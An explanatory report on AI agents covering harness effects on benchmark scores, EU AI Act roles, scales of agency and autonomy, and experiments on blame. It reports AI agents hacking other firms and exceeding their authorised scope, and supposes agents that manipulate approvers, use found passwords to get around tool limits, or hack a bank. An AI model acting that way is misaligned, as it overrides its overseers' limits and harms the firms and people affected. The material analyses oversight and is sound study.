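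Both the model and the harness affected the scores. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the harness's role, although the article is useful on the details. OpenAI's two settings raised Sol only to 38.3% on the public games, below its estimate of 48% for the average human tester. Changing the model also made a large difference: on the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, changed both the model and the harness, and admits that its own coverage repeated it.

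ARC Prize reports results only for the adapter's two features combined, so it is also unclear which contributed more. Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", when there was presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve. Compaction may therefore matter more than it appears to, but finding out would require testing each feature alone.

Neither 62.7% nor 99.9% measures the model alone, because Astra could not make a single move without a harness. The Standard harness tests, among other things, whether a model can identify the information it will need later. ARC Prize defends this test because it treats every company's models alike and because, in ARC Prize's view, a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to pass it. That makes the Standard harness the better choice for comparing models. The adapter result is a better guide to how Astra will perform in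 use, since OpenAI says it uses the same two settings in its own products.

Neither score shows that Astra is an AGI, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that it is. Unlike most work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

ARC Prize also tried a harness called PRO-LONG, which let Astra run its own code. For one maze game, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements. This extended what Astra could do, and ARC Prize says the results should be read as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The two main scores also each measure the combined performance of a model and a harness.

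### The AI Act's line

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, separates models from systems. Recital 97, part of its preamble, calls models "essential components of AI systems" but says they are not systems on their own. A model becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

The definitions in the EU AI Act follow the same division. According to the European Commission's page *Article 3*, an AI system is designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. Its definition does not mention autonomy or influence on an environment.

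Autonomy here means independence from supervision, and a system needs very little of it to count as an AI system. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list autonomy as an element of the definition. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), the guidelines contrast autonomy with full manual human involvement and tie it to the system's ability to infer outputs. The invoice assistant would therefore count as an AI system even if a clerk had to approve every payment, because the assistant itself infers which payments to request.

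The Act also considers autonomy at the level of the model, not only the system. The most capable general-purpose models can be designated as posing "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that a model's level of autonomy or tool use can be decisive in that designation. A model has no tools until somebody connects them, so this presumably refers to what the model could do once connected. This is a sensible way to assess a dangerous component, but the result depends on which other parts might later be connected to it.

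Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed hundreds of academic papers and more than 80 policy documents and standards to find where the boundary between models and systems lies. They traced the Act's definition of a system back through the OECD to Russell and Norvig's textbook. In 2022 the OECD wrote that a model can "interact with" an environment. Sun and colleagues call this a mistake, writing that "the capacity to act resides in the system, not in the model." A model that plays a game, for example, produces a probability for each action, and the software around it carries one out.

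For current neural networks, they define the model as the trained parameters plus the architecture needed to use them. The parts of an agent then sort as follows:

- The model includes its weights and any small trained add-ons that adjust them.
- The system also includes stored instructions to the model, databases that it consults, and tools.
- Filters are a borderline case, because some follow fixed rules and others have trained parameters of their own.

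By this definition, Astra was the same model on both ARC Prize harnesses, and agents are clearly systems.

Companies don't always follow the distinction between model and system when they label their documentation. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still calls its document for Gemini 3 Pro a "Model Card", although it also describes safety filters in the product. Sun and colleagues think a company that bundles a model with filters should still have the duties of a model provider.

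Two cases show why the line between model and system can matter. In 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the developers of a chat app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court found them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components they had added had drawn out the behaviour. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, partly over personal data used in training, and allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but the personal data may already have shaped the model's parameters.

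### Duties for the invoice assistant

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes three main roles in the Act: providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Suppose the firm operates in the EU and buys its invoice assistant from a software company, which built it on another company's model.

| Party | What it contributes | Role | Main duties |
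|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | The language model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model, comply with copyright rules and summarise the training data; if the model poses systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk |
| Software company | The harness, the banking tool and the finished product | Provider of an AI system | Avoid prohibited practices such as harmful manipulation; make sure people know when they are dealing with AI |
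| The firm | The decision to use the assistant, and access to its account | Deployer | Avoid prohibited uses; support its staff's understanding of AI |

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI would matter if the assistant wrote to suppliers about their invoices. If it only reads and pays invoices, there may be nobody to tell. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

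The firm is a deployer even if the assistant runs entirely on somebody else's computers. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the Commission's November guidelines base this status on responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, and do not require technical control. If the firm built the assistant and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

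The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and the assistant is probably not one of them. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the main areas of high-risk use, which include biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services, but not paying suppliers. Giving the assistant access to the payroll account would probably not change its classification, as long as it only transferred wages that people had set. If it started to decide how much each employee earned, the classification could well change. The Act's categories therefore depend more on what a system is used for than on what it can access. Other laws may cover some of what the Act leaves out, since *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that rules on data protection and cybersecurity can apply to an agent at the same time.

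*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) cites an argument by Veale and Borgesius that separating providers from deployers does not reflect how responsibility is spread in practice, or how systems change as people develop them. The paper adds that people often mistake a fairness test on a model for evidence that the whole arrangement is fair. The objection to separating these roles is strongest when one party needs information that another holds. *Regulating AI Agents* notes, for example, that a system provider depends on the model provider's assurances about how the model behaves.

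### Guidance and dates

The Commission's guidance on agents is still brief, and the Commission describes its thinking as "only preliminary". On its page about agents, it says they are not a separate category because the definitions of systems and models already cover them. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply.

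Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, including the powers to enforce it, according to the European Commission (2026). The transparency duties started on the same day, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to mark content as AI-generated. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for the areas that Arthur Cox lists from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

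Which authority supervises the invoice assistant depends on who built it. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models and the systems that providers build on their own models. National authorities oversee most other systems. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some about safety and security. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. Constantin adds that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

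A newer proposal does not distinguish between model and system. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes a bill that the Commission presented in November. The bill defines an "automated system" as software that can both make decisions and carry out actions with legal effects for its user. It can use one term for both model and system because the duties fall mainly on the trader who offers the software to consumers. The bill is not yet law, and its rules on agents would not cover the invoice assistant, because the firm is not a consumer.

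### The harness on both sides

Anthropic counts both the harness and the model as part of the brain. Under the Act, the harness belongs to the system, because it is one of the further parts that a model needs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats the harness as a separate part, which may also contain the points where a person must approve the model's actions.

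The Act's choice makes sense for assigning duties. Many companies can build harnesses around the same model, and the company that trained it may know nothing about them. It would be unfair to hold that company responsible for a harness someone else wrote.

The choice works less well when the model company also runs the harness. Suppose the firm builds its invoice assistant on Managed Agents. It writes the prompt, selects the tools and puts the assistant into service under its own name, so it is probably the system provider. But Anthropic runs the harness and says it will keep changing the harness as its models improve. An update could change which payments the assistant requests even if the firm changes nothing, and judging by the ARC-AGI-3 scores, a different harness can have a large effect. The firm would have a provider's duties for a component it does not control.

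The Act may already allow another answer, because it recognises "general-purpose AI systems", which serve many purposes and can be built into other companies' systems. Managed Agents seems to fit that description, in which case Anthropic would be a system provider too. The Commission's page on agents does not address the point. The Commission has planned guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a page on a Cypriot website. Until those guidelines settle the matter, the firm would be wise to have its contract require Anthropic to announce changes to the harness in advance. Sun and colleagues also expect companies to divide responsibilities by contract, and think this is acceptable as long as some identifiable party bears each duty.

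Regulators who test models face a different problem with the harness. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, but it will have to choose a harness to test how the model acts. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, it would have concluded that Astra could not beat many of these games. When testing for dangerous abilities, it is safer to use the most effective harness that a customer could plausibly build, because the provider cannot know which harness a customer will use.

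## Two separate scales for agency and autonomy in language-model agents

A firm that builds its invoice assistant on another company's model and harness still decides which accounts and records the assistant can access and when a person has to step in. Some researchers now put these two decisions on separate scales, calling the first "agency" and the second "autonomy".

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define agency as the capacity to form an intention to act and carry it out. They accept that machines may have no true intentions, and use "intention" loosely for whatever prompts an action. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without user involvement.

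Their examples show why one scale would not be enough. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency because it can do very little, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day, working through sums that nobody looks at. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback to improve its later actions has more agency and less autonomy than the calculator agent.

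The agency and autonomy scales don't correspond to deciding and acting. Agency here requires both a decision component that can form an intention and the means to carry it out. Giving the invoice assistant access to the payroll account would raise its agency, and presumably a better model would too. Autonomy depends on what the user has to do, so it describes neither the part that decides nor the part that acts.

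### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels according to the user's role. They keep the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code when asked | Plans the work and drives every step |
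| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and reads the reports | Edits the plan, analyses the data and can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks which topics to explore | Gives advice and requests changes, but cannot take over |
| 4 | Approver | Chooses the datasets and the report's format | Supplies passwords and approves important steps |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report | Can read the logs or switch the agent off |

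Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions for agents in sealed simulations and for material so complicated that a user's contributions would make the result worse. At Level 4, they worry that users will stop paying attention and approve whatever appears on the screen. A misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually persuading a bored user to approve riskier actions.

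The invoice assistant with a clerk is hard to place. The clerk has to approve every payment, and Feng and colleagues list approval before actions among the controls for Level 1. But the assistant reads the invoices, matches them to orders and decides what to pay, while the clerk only approves or rejects each payment, which is the user's role at Level 4. Level 4 seems the better fit, because the levels depend heavily on who does the planning. On that reading, a system can rank near the top for autonomy even though it cannot make any payment without a person's consent.

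Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, as when a chatbot puts a medical question to a specialist agent. If a second program approved the payments in place of the clerk, the assistant could stay at Level 4 with no person checking anything. Anyone who uses the level to measure human oversight would also need to know whether the user is a person.

### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body (a government agency, a nonprofit or a company) could issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer would hand over a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The issuer would then run its own private tests.

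Certificates could help correct safety rules based only on whether an agent can finish a task alone. Suppose a Level 5 agent can earn money by itself, and a Level 4 agent fails the same test because it needs somebody to click "approve". A rule based on the test would treat the Level 4 agent as safer, even though the risks are similar because it needs only one click. Certificates could also help developers who combine agents. A team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, and a team of only Level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it.

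The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. This requirement is prudent, but it qualifies the claim that autonomy is a separate design decision, because an agent with a new tool may no longer seek approval whenever it should.

A larger problem with the proposed test is that it can assign an agent a level that doesn't match the role its developers gave the user. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, the tester classes it as Level 5. If it fails, the tester allows approvals, then advice, and so on down the levels until the agent succeeds. Suppose the required rate is 90%. An agent that offers its user a choice at every stage, but carries on if nobody replies, gets 95% of the tasks right alone. The tester would class it as Level 5, even though its developers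 built it to consult the user. Another agent never consults anyone and gets 60% right. It would not qualify for Level 5, even though its developers gave the user no role.

The procedure therefore measures how much help an agent needs, which depends mostly on capability, but Feng and colleagues wanted to separate autonomy from capability. Logging how often the agent asks for help, and what it does when it gets no answer, would match their definition more closely.

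### A matching scale for agency

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep the five levels of autonomy and add five levels of agency. They work at a Bavarian state research institute and are mainly concerned with public bodies and other regulated organisations. They leave out intention and define agency as what a system can perceive and affect, which is very close to reach. Their levels run as follows:

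1. The system reasons over text that somebody supplies.
2. It uses safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

The invoice assistant is at Level 5 if it sends payments and at Level 4 if it only drafts them. Safin and Balta argue that agency covers whether an action can be undone, and autonomy covers whether somebody must approve it. For example, a clerk's approval does not make a payment to a stranger any easier to recover.

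The agency scale doesn't account for the size of the stakes, so payments of £5 and £5 million are both at Level 5. The scale also ranks read-only access below all changes to outside records, although an agent that reads medical files can do irreversible harm. Another problem is that Safin and Balta say a new tool raises agency only if it expands what the system can accomplish for the task at hand. Read literally, this means that giving the invoice assistant access to the payroll account would leave its agency unchanged, because that access doesn't help it pay suppliers. They can hardly intend this, since they also advise designers to remove tools that a task does not need.

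Safin and Balta describe four hypothetical systems, one for each combination of low or high agency and low or high autonomy. A chatbot that summarises whatever an official pastes into it has little of either, and they think it is hardly worth deploying as an agent. Their "supertool" can update official records, but only when an operator triggers each step. Their "autonomous monitor" scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, but cannot alter official records. They consider both practical even under strict rules. The last system carries out an entire procurement process and writes to authoritative records without anyone signing off. It promises the most value, but they think it faces the highest technical and legal barriers.

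### Six ways to move a system

Safin and Balta describe six tactics for changing a system's position on the two scales. All of them would work on the invoice assistant.

| Tactic | Effect | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Lowers autonomy | A clerk reviews every payment above £1,000 |
| Escalation | Lowers autonomy | The assistant asks a clerk when an invoice doesn't match its order |
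| Delegation to another agent | Raises autonomy | A second program, not a clerk, checks new bank details |
| Tool provisioning | Raises or lowers agency | The firm adds or removes access to an account |
| Tool fencing | Lowers agency | The banking tool rejects any payee who isn't on a fixed list |
| Write staging | Lowers agency | Payments wait as drafts until somebody releases them |

A checkpoint always stops the work at the same place, so an auditor can see where review happened. Escalation interrupts people less often, but it depends on the assistant recognising its own doubtful cases. Safin and Balta measure autonomy by human involvement, so they would not count the second program as a supervisor, and delegation therefore raises autonomy.

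A tactic aimed at one scale can also affect the other. Write staging, for example, is also a checkpoint if a clerk has to release each draft payment. If the assistant can release its own drafts, staging only adds a step, and the assistant can still make irreversible payments. Anyone assessing the assistant's agency therefore has to look at its supervision too, to find out who can release the drafts.

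One of Safin and Balta's worked examples is a public body that uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. At first an expert approved each dispatch. As the agent became more accurate, the designers removed this checkpoint and had it refer only low-confidence cases to an expert. They did not add write staging, because they considered the emails reversible and expected recipients to notice mistakes. This seems reasonable for internal post, but it relies on people to catch and correct the errors. Safin and Balta give no error rates, so the example illustrates the tactics but doesn't test them.

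### What the coupling amounts to

Safin and Balta mainly argue that agency and autonomy are defined separately but linked in practice. When a system runs with less supervision, people have fewer chances to correct its errors, so designers have to limit what it can do, whereas a closely supervised system can safely do more. Legal requirements for human oversight reinforce this tradeoff.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 20 errors. An error costs 1,000 if nobody can reverse it and 10 if somebody can. A reviewer, if there is one, catches a share c of the errors before they take effect. If k is the cost of an error that gets through:

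expected loss = 1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − c) × k

| Errors the reviewer catches | Loss if irreversible | Loss if reversible |
|---|---|---|
| None (no review) | 20,000 | 200 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 20 |
| 99% | 200 | 2 |

With no supervision and no way to reverse the actions, the firm expects to lose 20,000. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors cuts the expected loss to 2,000. If the firm instead makes the actions reversible and has no reviewer, the expected loss is 200. Review alone would match that only if the reviewer caught 99% of the errors, which looks optimistic given how people perform when machines do the selecting.

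Review removes the same proportion of the loss in both columns, so the two safeguards interact only when the cost of review is counted. If each review costs 1, reviewing all 1,000 irreversible actions costs 1,000 and saves 18,000. Reviewing the reversible ones also costs 1,000 but saves only 180, so the firm would be better off not reviewing them. The right amount of supervision therefore depends on what the agent can do, even though the firm can set the two independently.

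The same formula gives a rough version of the curves that Safin and Balta draw through their design space to connect equally workable designs. A firm that will accept a loss of 2,000 can use any combination for which (1 − c) × k is at most 100. It can tolerate costly errors if it has a good reviewer, or do without a reviewer if errors are cheap. Safin and Balta call their curves qualitative and leave quantifying them to later work. They also point out that a better model shifts the curves. In this example, a model with an error rate of 0.2% would reduce the loss as much as the 90% reviewer does, without changing agency or autonomy.

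The figure of 200 depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. An error costs 10 only if somebody notices it in time to reverse it. Suppose people notice 90% of the errors in time and the other 10% become permanent. The expected loss is then:

20 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 2,180

This is slightly worse than irreversible actions with a 90% reviewer. Reversibility lets the firm check payments after they go out instead of before, but somebody still has to check them. For the invoice assistant, the bookkeeper's Friday review is very useful if the bank can recall a payment for two weeks, and much less useful if it can recall one only for a day.

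### Scales that combine the two

Other researchers treat autonomy as one part of agency. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, an AI agent acts with limited external control, so close supervision makes a system less of an agent. Feng and colleagues would say that the supervised system has the same agency but less autonomy. This is partly a difference in wording, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also score autonomy and the other dimensions of agency separately. They give AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, the same middling autonomy score as the 2024 language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. But Claude scores much higher for efficacy, their term for a system's ability to perceive and affect its surroundings, because AlphaGo can only affect a game.

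They adapted their autonomy levels from the SAE driving scale. Their efficacy levels combine how much a system can change within its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that people have to turn the system's outputs into effects. These levels capture some of the stakes that Safin and Balta's scale omits. For example, a system with limited powers scores 1 out of 5 in a simulation and 3 in the physical world.

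However, the mediated category makes efficacy depend partly on human supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes them, and count this as a difference in efficacy. Feng and colleagues could describe the same contrast as a change in the user's role. Both descriptions are fair, as they were for the draft payments, so an organisation that scored a system on both scales could easily count one person as two safeguards.

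Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take a similar position to Safin and Balta on the practical question. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and its alignment is robust.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use a single scale. It grades systems by how much of a program's course the model controls:

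1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between two paths.
3. The model chooses which tool to run and with what input.
4. The model decides whether to continue and what to do next.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people increase as users give up control, and that developers should not build systems at the top level. They describe these systems as able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". They collected statements about agents from research, product marketing and news reports, then considered how the benefits and risks for values such as privacy, safety and accuracy would change from level to level. They did not measure accidents, so their conclusion rests on reasoning rather than statistics.

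Their best example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People compared the reports from different warning systems and found the error. In the formula, k was enormous, so even a small chance of catching the error was very valuable. The case supports keeping people involved in such decisions.

It is weaker support for ranking all systems by autonomy. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent might sit at the third level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, yet it runs without supervision and can do little harm. A coding agent that asks permission before every command would reach the top level if writing and running new code were enough to qualify. The words "beyond predefined constraints" may exclude it, but they also make the argument largely about what the system can access, rather than who directs it. Mitchell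 and colleagues themselves warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. The connection creates that danger, and removing it would help however much control the model has over the program.

If two systems have the same reach, Mitchell and colleagues are probably right that the less supervised one is usually riskier. If their reach differs, either one can be riskier, as in the table of losses.

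### How much autonomy people give their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Miles McCain and colleagues, examined millions of interactions to see how people use agents. It treats autonomy as a property of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product shape together. The findings suggest that Feng and colleagues leave out much of what shapes autonomy when they treat it as the developer's choice.

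Part of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The researchers timed each turn from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns changed more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, without a jump at each new model release. Anthropic infers from this smooth rise that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. That fits the view that autonomy is separate from capability, but users and their tasks were also changing, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

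Users also changed how much autonomy they gave the agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval of each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. This is plausible, although they may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction.

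A user who approves nothing but can step in at any moment has no clear place on Feng and colleagues' scale. Their Level 4 user gives approvals, and their Level 5 user can only shut the system down. An OECD scale, which Lassiter and Bent present alongside several others, does include a level at which the system acts unless a person stops it. Safin and Balta also accommodate this user by letting the Level 5 observer intervene, but this changes the level they borrowed. Two organisations could therefore both report "Level 5 autonomy" while giving their staff quite different powers.

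Claude also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These rates don't show whether it asked at the right moments.

The rest of the data is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from other companies' software built on Claude. Claude classified the calls, with some checks by the researchers. It judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, since Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none. The researchers also saw each call in isolation, so they could have missed a later review.

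The 0.8% is reassuring, but it still comes to about 8,000 actions in the sample. Given the loss example, we would want to know how many of those had a reviewer, but we can't work that out from the headline percentages. About 27% of calls had no person involved, and those could include all of the irreversible calls or none of them. Anthropic did score groups of similar actions for average risk and autonomy, and found few groups that were high on both. Many of the riskiest groups appeared to be security tests.

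The count also depends on what "irreversible" means. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, whereas Safin and Balta classed their public body's emails as reversible. The risk scores support the objection to ranking read-only access so low. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records scored 4.4 out of 10 for risk, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2.

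Anthropic concludes that rules should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The arithmetic supports it for reversible actions. For payments and final submissions, requiring approval could easily be worth the delay. Claude Code is also a favourable case, because programmers can usually test and review code before they release it.

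### Granted reach and actual reach

All these scales describe the reach a system is supposed to have, but its actual reach can differ from what developers grant. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under evaluation reached systems outside their authorized scope.

A less dramatic gap can arise if the firm tells its invoice assistant to use only the trading account, but the password in the banking tool also opens the payroll account. The assistant can then reach two accounts, although it is allowed to use only one. Safin and Balta propose putting the limit in the tool, so that the tool rejects any forbidden request from the model. This is much more reliable than an instruction in the prompt, but it covers only requests that go through that tool. An agent that can run code may find a saved password and log in to the bank another way.

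In the example with reversible actions and no reviewer, 20 errors cost 200. If just one of them occurs outside the drafts system and becomes permanent, the total is 19 × 10 + 1,000 = 1,190, almost six times as much. The firm would have gone without a reviewer because it wrongly believed that every action was reversible.

An autonomy certificate would have the same weakness if its issuer accepted the developer's list of tools without checking it. The issuer would have to look for routes not on the list, for example by leaving a working password where the agent could find it and seeing whether the agent used it.

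## Who is held responsible: an experiment, a tribunal and a government breach

When an AI agent goes further than its developers intended, the words people use for it may affect whom they blame. Suppose the invoice assistant pays a fraudster. The firm could report that its assistant paid the wrong account, or that the firm connected a language model to its bank and nobody checked until Friday. Both reports would be true, but the first directs attention to the assistant and the second to the firm.

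### Causing, acting for someone, and acting autonomously

In 2014 Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who write on the ethics of technology, distinguished three things people may mean when they call an artificial system an agent. Causal agency means the system makes a difference to what happens, and surrogate agency means it acts for somebody else. The third is autonomous agency.

The invoice assistant has causal agency, because suppliers get paid when it runs, and surrogate agency, because it pays them on the firm's behalf. Whether it has autonomous agency depends on what "autonomous" means. Engineers mean roughly independence from supervision. Moral philosophers mean self-government, the traditional basis of responsibility, since we hold people answerable for what they do because we think it was up to them. With no clerk supervising it, the assistant is autonomous in the engineers' sense,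 but hardly anyone would say it is in the moral sense.

The philosopher Fabio Tollon accepts causal and surrogate agency but objects to autonomous agency. He argues that even the engineers' sense of "autonomous" misdescribes how people develop these systems. For example, people chose the assistant's model, wrote its prompt and gave it access to the account, even if it then runs alone all week. He also argues that people who use the word for machines bring in its moral sense too, and end up discussing free will. We would then have to settle whether people are autonomous before we could say whether software is.

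The point about free will works better as advice on vocabulary than as an argument about responsibility. Courts hold people responsible without settling the free-will debate, by asking narrower questions such as whether a person knew what she was doing. The advice is still good, because people can easily move from saying that a system "ran without supervision" to saying that it "is answerable for what it did", and the first claim doesn't support the second. If anything, the lack of supervision is a reason to ask who decided to leave the system unsupervised.

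Johnson and Mario Verdicchio made the related argument in 2017 that talk of autonomous AI leads people to credit machines with something like human autonomy and to overlook the people who design and deploy the machines. They called this oversight "sociotechnical blindness".

A firm can also make the opposite mistake of accepting responsibility without explaining what went wrong. Suppose two firms pay the same fraudster, one because a clerk mistyped an account number and the other because its language model acted on a forged email. If both report only that "the firm paid the wrong account", the second firm might retrain its clerks when it ought to restrict its banking tool. To avoid this, its report has to include what the model selected.

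A careful report can describe the model's contribution as well as the people's, because doing so requires only that the model have causal agency, which Tollon accepts. The remaining worry is that readers will excuse the people once they learn that a machine did it, and researchers can test whether readers react this way.

### Who hacked the bank?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, published by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado in March 2026, describes five experiments on how people divide responsibility between a person and an AI. The 689 participants, recruited online in the UK and the US, each read a short story in which hackers cause losses at a fictional bank, with a widely used AI system and a man called Henry Brown both involved. They rated the AI and Brown from 0 to 100 on how far each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved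 and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each of them.

In the first experiment, with 50 participants, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack into accounts. Participants rated the AI 80 for cause and 78 for blame, and Brown 42 and 45. The effect sizes were 0.78 for cause and 0.66 for blame. Each effect size is the average gap between the AI's and Brown's ratings, divided by how much that gap varies between participants. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

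The second experiment changed who chose the goal and the means, and the third swapped the roles of Brown and the AI.

| What happens in the story | Cause: Brown | Cause: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack and the AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI sets the goal itself and chooses to hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
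| The AI orders the hack and Brown carries it out | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money and Brown chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

How much participants blamed Brown and the AI depended on who chose the means. When the AI chose to hack the bank, participants blamed Brown 37 points less than when he ordered the hack, and blamed the AI 27 points more. Both effects are large, with effect sizes of 1.36 and 0.86.

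Whether the AI also set the goal made almost no difference to the ratings, and none of them changed significantly. In the version where it did, Brown mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI infers that money would increase its own influence. Luck and d'Inverno's theory distinguishes autonomous agents from other agents by whether they generate goals, and Carro and Lagnado cite later work by Luck and d'Inverno when they define autonomy. Just over 50 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Brown also received 49 points of blame although he did little more than confide in a chatbot, so some participants may have treated the middle of the scale as a default.

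The version in which Brown orders the hack is harder to interpret, because his character changes along with the AI's role. The story calls him "a malicious user", and he asks for a crime. People would probably blame him more whatever tool he used. A cleaner test would compare Brown ordering lawful steps that turn out badly with an AI choosing the same steps itself.

When the roles were swapped, participants judged the human more harshly than the AI for the same choice. They gave Brown 94 points of blame for choosing to hack the bank, and the AI 74. When one party ordered the hack and the other obeyed, Brown got 87 points whether he gave the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought a person could have refused, whereas an AI following an order seemed more like a tool. If so, participants partly relied on the moral sense of autonomy, but they still gave the obedient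 AI 47 points of blame.

### Adding a developer and dividing the machine

The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, Brown asks only for money, and the company has failed to do adequate security tests. The company scored about 82 for both cause and blame. The AI scored 73 for cause and 68 for blame, not far below its scores when the story had no developer. Brown's scores dropped to 38 and 36, even though this version made him look worse, because he left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping and the developer expected users to watch it.

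In the other version, the company knew from its tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. The company scored 78 for cause and blame, so participants still held it responsible even though a machine had acted on the orders of a criminal, Brown. But the company is careless in both versions, so the results don't show how people would judge a careful one.

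The fifth experiment bears most directly on whether to separate the part that decides from the system that acts. It divided the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and an "agentic tool", which had the access to carry it out. When Brown had asked only for money, participants held the tool somewhat more responsible than the language model that directed it. The tool scored 78 for cause and 79 for blame, compared with 69 and 70 for the language model, and both differences were statistically significant. When Brown had ordered the hack, the two scored about the same.

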